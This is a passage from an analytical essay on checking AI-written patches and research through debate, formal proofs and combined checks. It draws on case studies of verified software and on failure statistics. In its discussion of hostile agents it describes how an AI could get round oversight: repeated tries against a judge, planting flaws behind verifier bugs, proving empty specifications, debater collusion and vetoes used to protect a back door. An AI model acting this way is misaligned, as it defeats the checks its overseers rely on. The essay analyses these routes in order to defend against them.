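TASTE tests only judging, since no AI argues for either proposal before the model chooses. It is relevant here because debate needs a judge, and because the safety case for debate in the earlier example relies on checking research done by an AI.

Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

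A debate might still help such a judge by pointing out a flaw it missed. But in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising good answers. If even the best model agrees with experts only slightly more often than chance, there may be no suitable critic. In addition, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would turn out better.

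### Ten tries at a judge

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 12% of bad answers, and a coding agent wants to get a back door past it. If the agent may submit ten different patches and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 72%.

For this chance to be at most 1%, the judge could accept no more than about one bad patch in 1,000. By the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 clean trials, a company could be 95% confident of that only after the judge had rejected about 3,000 randomly chosen bad patches without a mistake. The programming test by Elasky and colleagues had only 976 problems, and many of the proposed answers were correct.

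Average accuracy can hide the danger. Suppose the same judge accepts 90% of good patches. If 10% of patches are bad, its accuracy is about 90%, and only 1.5% of the patches it accepts are bad. If an agent turns hostile and 90% of its patches are bad, the judge's accuracy is still 88%, but 55% of the patches it accepts are bad.

Real attempts aren't independent. If all ten patches use a trick that the judge recognises, ten tries are no better than one. If the agent learns from each rejection, its chances may be better than 72%. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each of ten programming problems, then selected the one that a weaker judge rated most highly. As the number of candidates rose from one to 20, the judge became more likely to approve the selected solution, but that solution became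 less likely to be correct.

Adding a critic removed this effect, and accuracy then rose with the number of candidates. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further, but lowered it on formal mathematics problems. These results are tentative because they cover only 28 questions across three kinds of task, but they support the view that a critic is most useful when a system is searching for the judge's mistakes.

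The company can also stop the agent after one rejection and have a person investigate, which cuts the chance of a bad patch getting through from 72% to 12%. Even without this rule, the agent would on average collect about seven rejections before getting a bad patch through. If the judge rejects only 10% of good patches, an honest agent would almost never have seven rejections in a row, so the company should treat such a run as a warning sign.

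### Where the results justify relying on debate

The evidence is strongest for programming and mathematics, where developers can check a sample of verdicts against the truth. Debate is a reasonable way to train models and filter their answers in these fields, if the critic outperforms the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers should set their safety margin by how often the judge accepts wrong answers, including answers from a model trained to fool it, and by how many tries the model gets. For example, if the judge rejected all of 300 randomly chosen bad patches, a developer could be 95% confident that it accepts at most 1% of such patches. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds would be at most 9.6%. That risk may be acceptable for a patch that is easy to undo, but not for a patch to software that controls a power station.

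Debate is useful as advice when people judge factual questions. In the two recent experiments that measured people's accuracy before and after a debate, individual judges were right 58% and 70% of the time afterward, so a developer should expect roughly a third of verdicts on comparable questions to be wrong. Someone who has to decide anyway is probably better off reading a debate than listening to one adviser, but shouldn't take an irreversible step just because one side won.

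No experiment here shows that debate leads to better decisions on research proposals or other questions without an answer key. A company could still use debate to collect objections for experts to consider. But it shouldn't let the verdict alone decide whether an AI's safety research is sound, because debate has no measured error rate on such questions from which to calculate a margin.

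## What still fails in systems that were proved correct

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers. They can test proofs in a similar way, by trying to break a program that has been proved correct. If such attempts never succeeded, a company with a proof could stop testing. The best evidence comes from software, where people have been attacking verified programs since at least 2011.

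### Random programs for a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces does what the original C program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Because nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, they compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared what they printed. A compiler whose result differed from the rest was probably wrong. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct meaning, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and compilers may legitimately disagree about those.

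"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and at first this included the formally verified compiler CompCert. In one case, CompCert miscompiled a function that checks whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the compiled code returned false. This bug and five others were in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, the front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the rest of the compiler.

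Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores a signed number in 16 bits, so the number can't be lower than −32,768, but CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432. The description omitted the limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such numbers, and it did.

Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the newer version and found no case where it generated wrong code. They had found optimiser bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert.

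Regehr, who helped to create Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no bugs in either. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean trials, each run gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on such programs is below about three in a million. But in the second run, the unverified compilers GCC and Clang made no mistakes either, probably because their developers had spent years fixing the bugs Csmith found. So testing alone can bring a compiler to a very low failure rate on the kind of program used in the tests. In 2011, Csmith's programs had no recursion, strings or floating-point numbers, so a clean run on them is no evidence about programs with those features.

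*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) looks again at what can still fail in CompCert, a decade after the first tests. All the problems it discusses were outside the verified parts, either in the specification or in code that the developers trusted without proof. There was more of this trusted code than one might expect.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers so that it can keep running if one of them crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to get right, because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which had a machine-checked proof about how its servers behave. The researchers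 read the code and ran the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false operating-system errors.

They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and 11 were in what they call the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Most of the shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. Each came from a difference between what the verified code relied on and what the surrounding software did. These are five of them:

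| System | What the developers assumed | What can happen instead | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a client's whole request | It returns only part of the request | The server crashes |
| Verdi | If the file of saved data won't open, it doesn't exist | The operating system is briefly short of memory | The server silently forgets earlier operations |
| Verdi | A client's text contains no line breaks | A client puts some in deliberately | One request runs as several commands |
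| Chapar | Each update arrives once | The network delivers an update twice | An old value overwrites a newer one |
| Verdi | A function never runs out of stack memory | A server that has fallen 500,000 requests behind asks for all of them | The server that tries to help it crashes |

In the last case, the function that crashed was a translation of verified code. The proof covered what the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

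Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked for protocol bugs specifically. For comparison, only 12 of the 555 bugs they collected from reports on four unverified systems were in the protocol. But most of the others were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked. Among bugs in communication, recovery, logging and the protocol itself, 12 out of 58 were protocol bugs. If the 11 shim bugs had fallen across these components in the same proportions, two or three would have been protocol bugs, and the chance of having none would have been about 8%. That is some evidence that the proofs worked, and the long, deliberate search makes it stronger. In addition, IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

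### Faults in the verification tools

One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build program accept any code, even code that asserted a plain falsehood. The build program ran a verifier on each file and checked the verifier's output for errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier still printed its usual summary, with no errors, and then a second message about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the summary, reported success and built the software. This could easily happen in practice, because IronFleet came with a prover that couldn't start. It had been packaged with libraries for the wrong kind of processor.

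In another case, a user interrupted the verifier halfway through and got a message that the files had passed. Neither bug was in the part of the verifier that reasons about programs. Simple tests that deliberately make verification fail can expose such bugs, because a working verifier should report the failure.

Fuzzers also find mistakes in the tools that reason about programs. Donaldson recounts that researchers used the fuzzer Csmith to test Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs for faults, and found fifty bugs, which Frama-C's developers fixed. Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith, by showing that some of the programs Csmith generated had undefined behaviour, which they were meant to avoid.

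Donaldson and his colleagues built a fuzzer called Equifuzz to test the commercial tools that chip companies use to check that a circuit matches its specification. Equifuzz generates a complicated design that is certain to do something trivial, such as always output 5. If the tool reports that the design is not equivalent to "output 5", it often shows the output it computed instead, say 7. The testers then use the tool to check whether the design always outputs 7. If the tool proves that it does, it has proved something false. *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers* (Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues, 2025), a seminar report, describes seven bugs that made these tools accept false equivalences and five that made them fail to prove true ones. It also describes a fuzzer that found 25 new bugs in three automatic provers, including Z3, which IronFleet used.

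Donaldson nevertheless doubts how much such bugs matter, and writes that he is "not fully sold" on their dangers. At the seminar he presented the case against looking for them with fuzzers. For a verifier bug to cause a disaster, the program must also have a bug, the verifier bug must hide it, every other test and review must miss it, and it must do serious harm in use. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all programs have a bug, a verifier bug hides one program bug in 10,000, other checks miss a fifth of those, and a tenth of the ones they miss do serious harm. Then the chance of a disaster is

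0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million for each program. Donaldson's side argued that a wrong specification or a compiler bug is more likely to cause trouble.

The other side replied that one faulty verifier can affect many programs, and that developers increasingly verify programs instead of testing them, so another check is less likely to catch what the verifier missed.

Donaldson's argument is good if the two bugs coincide by accident, but much weaker if whoever writes the program wants it to fail. A hostile AI could first find a bug in the verifier, then write a program with a flaw that the bug hides. The probabilities above would no longer apply, because the AI would have arranged for several of the conditions to hold together. Fonseca and colleagues also note that verifier bugs matter more when the programmer is an adversary. Someone who accepts proofs from an untrusted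 AI therefore has more reason to fuzz the checker than a company that trusts its own engineers.

### Specifications that prove too little

Fonseca and colleagues also found a gap in IronFleet's specification. If a client gets no reply, it resends its request, and the server shouldn't carry out the request twice, or a customer making a bank transfer would pay twice. IronFleet's servers handled this correctly, but the specification didn't require it. The researchers disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, unlike the researchers, they didn't understand the property they had proved to include this requirement.

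Chapar had a specification that was effectively empty. Its example photo-sharing program had a check meant to ensure that anyone who could see the post announcing a photo could also see the photo. By mistake, the check tested for the post instead of the photo, in code that ran only if the post was there, so it could never fail, whatever the servers did.

People wrote both of these specifications and had no incentive to make them weak. An AI that developers reward for every accepted proof would have that incentive, because empty theorems are the easiest to prove. For example, it might prove that the image program never writes outside its memory "for every file whose header has a negative length". If headers can't have a negative length, this is true of any program, and a proof assistant would accept it. Donaldson therefore recommends special care before letting AI write specifications as well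 as proofs.

Fairly simple tests can expose such theorems. The company could collect a thousand real image files and count how many meet the theorem's conditions. If none do, the theorem is useless. It could also ask the AI to prove the same theorem about the old version of the program, which still has the security flaw. If the AI succeeds, the theorem doesn't rule out the flaw. (If it fails, the theorem may still be too weak, since the AI may just not have found the proof.)

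Fonseca and colleagues automated a similar test with a tool that disables random pieces of a program and looks for versions that still pass verification. Depending on which function they gave it, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts to rediscover the gap in IronFleet's specification. An AI that understood the code might need fewer. A person would still have to look at each version that passed, because some changes are harmless.

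### The attack on a proved Wi-Fi handshake

In 2017, most Wi-Fi networks used a security protocol called WPA2. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had published security proofs for the handshake and for an encryption method that uses the key. But that year, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could decrypt traffic without learning the key or the Wi-Fi password.

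Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, describe the basic attack, in which the attacker sits between the phone and the router:

1. The router sends the third message. The phone installs the key and sets its packet counter to 0.
2. The phone sends the fourth message to confirm this, and the attacker blocks it.
3. The phone begins to send encrypted packets, and the counter goes up with each one.
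4. The router has received no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
5. The phone installs the same key again and sets the counter back to 0.

Reusing a counter with the same key is harmful because the two together determine which bits of a packet the encryption flips. Suppose the attacker knows that one packet was 1010 and sees it encrypted as 1100. The encryption flipped the second and third bits. If the phone later sends another packet with the same key and counter, and it appears as 0101, the attacker flips those two bits back and reads 0011.

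The proofs showed that the key stays secret and that no outsider can pose as the phone or the router during the handshake. Both remain true during the attack, but the proofs didn't model when a device installs the key. The flaw was in how the handshake and the encryption worked together, which is the problem of composition that RESI wants to study.

Vanhoef found the flaw while reading the OpenBSD operating system's handshake code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. The function can also run twice without an attacker, if background noise destroys the fourth message. A fuzzer that dropped messages at random and checked for repeated counters could therefore have found the flaw years earlier.

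Finding a repair was harder. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one and argued informally that it would work, and the body that maintains the Wi-Fi standard adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both repairs. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. The model covered repeated messages, the mode in which a device sleeps to save power, and what an attacker can learn when a counter repeats. They used an automated prover to show that some of the later repairs stop these attacks and a much larger class of others.

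Informal arguments about a repair to WPA2 had failed twice, and a proof finally gave people good reason to trust one. But the researchers knew what to put in their model because someone had already broken the protocol. Their theorem also covers only the design of WPA2, so the software on a particular phone can still have bugs. Some Android phones, for example, responded to the original attack by installing an all-zero key, which made their traffic especially easy to read.

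### The quadcopter that hackers couldn't take over

The strongest evidence for proofs comes from HACMS, the DARPA programme that put verified components into real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the programme first gave professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles, including their documentation and source code. The hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves.

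Engineers spent the next 16 months rebuilding the quadcopter, which ended up with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved three things about the whole system:

- It is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks, including the one on the image program.
- It ignores every message that lacks the right credentials or format.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

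The hackers then had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and couldn't break in.

This result is impressive, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security. The new one had a different chip, a new operating system and new programming languages, and it checked who had sent each message. That check alone would probably have stopped the first hijacking, even without a proof. A better test would give hackers two quadcopters with the same design, one built with proofs and one with ordinary engineering and testing.

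The test also had a narrow scope. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the hackers weren't allowed to touch the quadcopter. The third theorem applies only to messages that arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio. Even so, these hackers had found a way into every vehicle at the start, and they knew exactly how the new one worked. Their failure is good evidence that the rebuilt system was much more secure.

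### Where to aim the tests

If the proof is valid, any failure in these cases must, by definition, come from the trusted base or concern something that nobody proved. We learn from experience that such failures are common enough to be worth looking for, and where they tend to occur.

The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the three distributed systems were mostly in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet. Those lines are a tiny fraction of the trusted base, which also includes the operating system and the hardware. But the study concentrated on the systems' own code and didn't look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so bugs there may be more common than its count suggests. Fuzzing automatic provers has shown that verifiers do have bugs.

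Tests aimed at these places can be very efficient. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that checks only what the verified code relies on. For example, one test connects directly to Verdi's shim layer and checks that messages between servers arrive intact. The set can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For CompCert, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* recommends focusing on whether the formal description of assembly language matches what real processors do.

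A failure in the trusted base can also affect other systems. One of Chapar's bugs came from a function in the standard library of the OCaml programming language, and other verified systems use the same library. If a message was too large to send, the function kept the beginning and could attach it to a later message. The documentation didn't mention this. The researchers reported the problem to OCaml's developers, who confirmed it and began to discuss fixes.

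The company could spend less time fuzzing the patched image program's source code for out-of-bounds memory writes, since the proof covers those. It would do better to run the compiled program when the disk is full, when a file ends halfway through, or when the operating system refuses a request for memory, because the proof makes assumptions about all of these. It should also test that the proof checker rejects some false theorems. It still needs ordinary tests for everything outside the specification, such as how long the program takes to open a large picture.

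## How much a second check adds, and when it does harm

A company that worries about gaps in its proofs and mistakes in its debates can require each patch to pass both checks. If each check let through 1% of harmful patches, and their errors were independent, one in 10,000 harmful patches would pass both. Engineers who build safety systems have argued for decades about when it is justified to assume independence.

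### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected to show that it was free of faults. The requirement was that it fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that one could plausibly claim it has no design faults. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail in the same emergency.

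Let *f* be the share of emergencies in which the main system fails. The backup is either perfect, which means that it never fails, or imperfect, and *q* is the probability that it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then argue as follows:

1. The reactor shuts down if the main system works or if the backup is perfect. So both can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
2. An imperfect backup would probably still work in some of the emergencies where the main system fails. They ignore this and assume that it fails in all of them, which can only overstate the danger.
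3. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fact about its design and is the same in every emergency. If we already know *f*, learning that the backup is imperfect tells us nothing about whether the main system will fail next time. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

The result is

probability that both fail ≤ *f* × *q*.

You can't find how often two systems fail together by multiplying their ordinary failure rates. Suppose 10% of emergencies are hard, and each system fails in 10% of the hard ones and never in the easy ones. Each system then fails 1% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%. But both systems face the same hard emergencies. Even if their failures within those emergencies are independent, they fail together in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of all emergencies, which is ten times the multiplied rate.

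The bound holds only if emergencies arrive at random, in the same proportions as when *f* was measured, and the two systems share very little machinery. A system with a valid proof is still not "perfect" if its specification is wrong, so *q* has to include the chance of that error.

### The patch with two checks

Suppose a company's debates miss 5% of harmful patches. The company also requires a proof for each patch, and there is a 2% chance that the specification omits the harm. If the rest of the trusted base is sound, the bound is

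0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is correct if the specification is either right for every patch or wrong, and the 2% is the chance that it is wrong. More often, a specification covers some harms and leaves out others, as the rule about memory does. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well a formal property matches the real danger can vary from case to case, so they treat it as a failure rate and not as a chance of imperfection. If the specification covers 98% of harmful patches and omits the other 2%, step 3 no longer applies. The company then needs to know how often debate misses the harms that the specification omits:

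| Share of the omitted harms that debate misses | Harmful patches that pass both checks |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 100% | 2% |

In the last row, debate adds nothing. This could happen if the judge decides what counts as harm by reading the specification.

All three rows fit the same overall result for debate. The omitted harms are only 2% of the total, so debate could miss every one of them, miss about 3% of the rest, and still miss only 5% overall. Trials on ordinary harmful patches would hardly show which row applies. A better test is to delete a clause from the specification, such as the one that valid images must still open, and see whether debate catches patches that break the deleted rule. If it caught all of 60 randomly chosen patches of this kind, the company could be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of such patches. Harms nobody has thought of may be harder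 to spot than violations of a rule someone knew to write, so even this test is probably too optimistic.

A hostile agent doesn't choose its patches at random. If it finds a gap in the specification, it can put every harmful patch there, and the gap will still be there on the next try. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a gap, and the agent gets ten independent tries at a debate that misses 5% of harmful patches. The chance that at least one gets through is

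0.02 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 0.8%,

or eight times the bound for a single patch.

### Doubts that rise together

The calculation so far treats the 5% and the 2% as known, but the company has to estimate both, and if one turns out worse than estimated, the other may too. If debate does worse than expected in trials, the staff may have misunderstood what the program was for, and then the specification is probably wrong too.

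Suppose the company is 90% sure that its staff understood the program. If they did, debate misses 3% of harmful patches and the specification has a 1% chance of being wrong. If they didn't, the figures are 23% and 11%. The averages are still 5% and 2%, but the chance that both checks fail is

(0.9 × 0.03 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.23 × 0.11) ≈ 0.28%,

nearly three times the 0.1% from multiplying the averages.

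Littlewood and Rushby account for this by including a probability *C* that some shared cause defeats both checks. The chance that both fail is then at most *C* + (*f* × *q*). For a well-designed shutdown system, they suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, one in 1,000 for *f* and one in 100 for *q*, which gives two in 100,000. Half of that comes from the shared cause. If *C* were 1% for the patch, the total would be 1.1%, and a tenfold improvement in debate would reduce it only to 1.01%. The company would do much better to look for weaknesses that the two checks share.

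*C* is hard to estimate. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, takes another approach to dependent doubts, which Littlewood and Rushby describe as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident that debate misses at most 5% of harmful patches, and 90% confident that the specification has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the claims multiply to 0.1% and the doubts add to 15%. The company can then be at least 85% confident in the 0.1% bound, however the doubts are related, but that may not be enough for a dangerous system.

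### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known evidence on shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a version they trusted.

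Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after problems in an earlier experiment. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes either, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms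 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In the same data, adding a second version also helped a great deal. The average version failed 702 of the million tests, while two versions picked at random would both fail about 13, which is fewer by a factor of about 54. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been about 1,900. Someone who multiplied the failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk but would still have been right to add the second version.

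### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are trying N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded a weaker one, it scored it too highly because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

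Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

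Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers with error rates *p* and *q* both accept a false claim:

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

If two checks have error rates of 5% and 2%, a correlation of only 0.3 between their errors raises the chance that both fail together from 0.1% to 1%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations between models of about 0.25 to 0.42. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. With one way of reading the models' judgments, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures are for pairs of models, so the correlation between a debate and a proof could be quite different.

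A proof and a debate should be less likely to miss the same harm if people write the specification, because a proof checker like Lean doesn't have a language model's misconceptions. But if a model writes the specification, two copies of that model debate a patch, and a similar model judges the debate, a harm that this kind of model tends to overlook could get past both checks. To avoid this, a company could have people write the specification and give the debaters a plain account of what users need instead of the formal text.

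Debate has an advantage over voting because a model with the correct answer can try to convince the judge even when most of the other models disagree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the majority often outvoted a model with the correct answer. A debate that ends by choosing one of the models' answers can't help if they are all wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

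Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to whole approaches to alignment. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. They also compare debate with Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and others that aims for safety guarantees. They list five general weaknesses of debate, such as the risk that the debaters collude. They judge that three of these don't apply to Scientist AI and mark the other two as unclear. This gives some support to combining debate with guarantees, but their judgement is tentative and they didn't measure anything.

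### When a proof lowers confidence

A favourable result from a second check can even make people less confident. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert who uses test results and a proof to support the claim that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The tests rely on an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether each output is right, and the proof relies on a specification. Either the oracle or the specification could be wrong, and if one is, the other probably is too.

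Combining tests with a proof usually helps. In one example, an expert's doubt is 12% with the tests alone, 12% with the proof alone and 4.5% with both. Multiplying the two 12% figures would give 1.4%, about a third of the doubt the expert should have.

In another example, the program passes 10,006 tests and the expert is 99.96% confident. Then somebody proves that the program meets its specification, and the expert's confidence falls to 96.7%. The expert began by believing that fewer than one program in 100 is perfect, and that an imperfect program would almost never pass a proof against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright also assume, pessimistically, that any program passes a proof against a wrong specification. The proof was therefore about 90 times as likely to succeed if the specification was wrong as if it was correct. Its success raises the expert's doubt about the specification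 from 0.04% to 3.7%, which lowers confidence in the program because a program with a wrong specification is usually unreliable in this example.

Littlewood and Wright suspect few real experts hold such beliefs, and they take no position on whether this happens in practice. But their reasoning is sound, and it matters more now that AI produces so many proofs. If an AI proves a large, messy program correct in a minute, the theorem may well be too weak.

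Adding tests to a proof looks safer than adding a proof to tests. Littlewood and Wright searched for a case in which clean tests, meaning tests that find no failures, lowered confidence after a successful proof, and they found none. They also proved that this can't happen in their model if the claim is that the program never fails. But the tests may add almost nothing. In one example, clean tests alone raised confidence from 59% to 71%, but after a successful proof they raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

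### Requiring both or accepting either

What a second check achieves also depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Checks reject good work as well as bad. Suppose debate rejects 10% of good patches because the judge believes a false objection, and the proof requirement rejects 12% because nobody finds a proof. If the errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Harmful patches accepted | Good patches rejected |
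| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate alone | 5% | 10% |
| Proof alone | 2% | 12% |
| Accept only if both approve | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Accept if either approves | 6.9% | 1.2% |

The 20.8% is 1 − (0.90 × 0.88), and the 6.9% is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98). These numbers change if the errors overlap, but requiring both checks can never let through more harmful patches than the proof alone. Accepting a patch that passes either check loses the protection the proof provided, because it lets through at least as many harmful patches as debate alone.

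The company may therefore reject a patch that has a proof if the debate goes against it, but it shouldn't accept a patch without a proof just because it won a debate. The company will be tempted to make exceptions, because 12% of its good patches are stuck without a proof. It would be safer to give the prover more time, simplify the patch, or have people correct the specification and try again.

A debate veto stops some harmful patches that a proof misses, but it also rejects good ones. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 patches, of which 100 are harmful. With the proof alone, the company accepts two harmful patches and rejects 1,188 good ones. Adding the veto stops 1.9 more harmful patches on average, but rejects another 871 good ones. The veto is therefore worth adding if one harmful patch does more damage than about 460 needless rejections. If each rejection takes up half an hour of an engineer's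 time, that is 230 hours of work, which is worth spending to prevent a back door in a power station's software, but not a misplaced icon. If debate misses half of the harms that the specification omits, the veto rejects roughly twice as many good patches for each harmful one it stops. If debate misses all of them, the veto rejects good patches with no benefit.

Littlewood and Rushby discuss two aircraft incidents that show how the wrong rule can cause trouble in either direction. In 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the computers that should have moved fuel between the tanks had failed to do so. A separate monitor also measured the fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam.

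In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had been programmed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor classified the accurate data as a fault and triggered a reset, as its specification required.

Whether a veto is safe depends on what happens next. Rejecting a patch usually leaves the old program running, which is fine unless attackers are already exploiting its flaw. In that case, the company might take the program offline or ask a person to decide quickly. A person should review vetoes anyway, since a hostile debater could block a patch to keep its own back door open.

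### Choosing the checks

Whether to use both methods depends on how much damage a mistake could do, how well the specification covers it, whether debate catches what the specification omits, and what the checks cost. For the most dangerous systems, nobody can measure well enough whether two checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability such systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two checks fail together at most once in a billion cases, a company would need about three billion trials without a joint failure. If it can't run that many and a mistake would be catastrophic, it shouldn't rely on a tiny probability of joint failure calculated by multiplying the checks' separate failure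 rates.

The table below shows when each choice makes sense. If a case fits two rows, the company should follow the more cautious one, unless delay is dangerous.

| Choice | Stakes | Specification | Independence | Cost | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof only | Any, if little beyond the proof is in doubt | Short, complete and agreed | Debate would only repeat what the proof covers | Debate would reject too much good work for the harm it stops | Computing a greatest common divisor |
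| Debate only | Low, and people can undo mistakes | Nobody can write down what matters | Not needed, but trials must show how often debate misses harm, including when a model tries to fool the judge | A proof would cost more than the mistakes it prevents | Choosing the clearer of two error messages |
| Both, with debate able to veto | High, but a rejection is safe | Covers the main dangers but may omit some | Debate catches harms deliberately left out of the specification | One harmful result costs more than the extra rejections | The patch for the image program |
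| Neither: hold back | Catastrophic or irreversible | Omits serious harms | Unknown, or both checks share a blind spot | Waiting costs less than the expected damage | Releasing a much more powerful AI because another AI's research found it safe |
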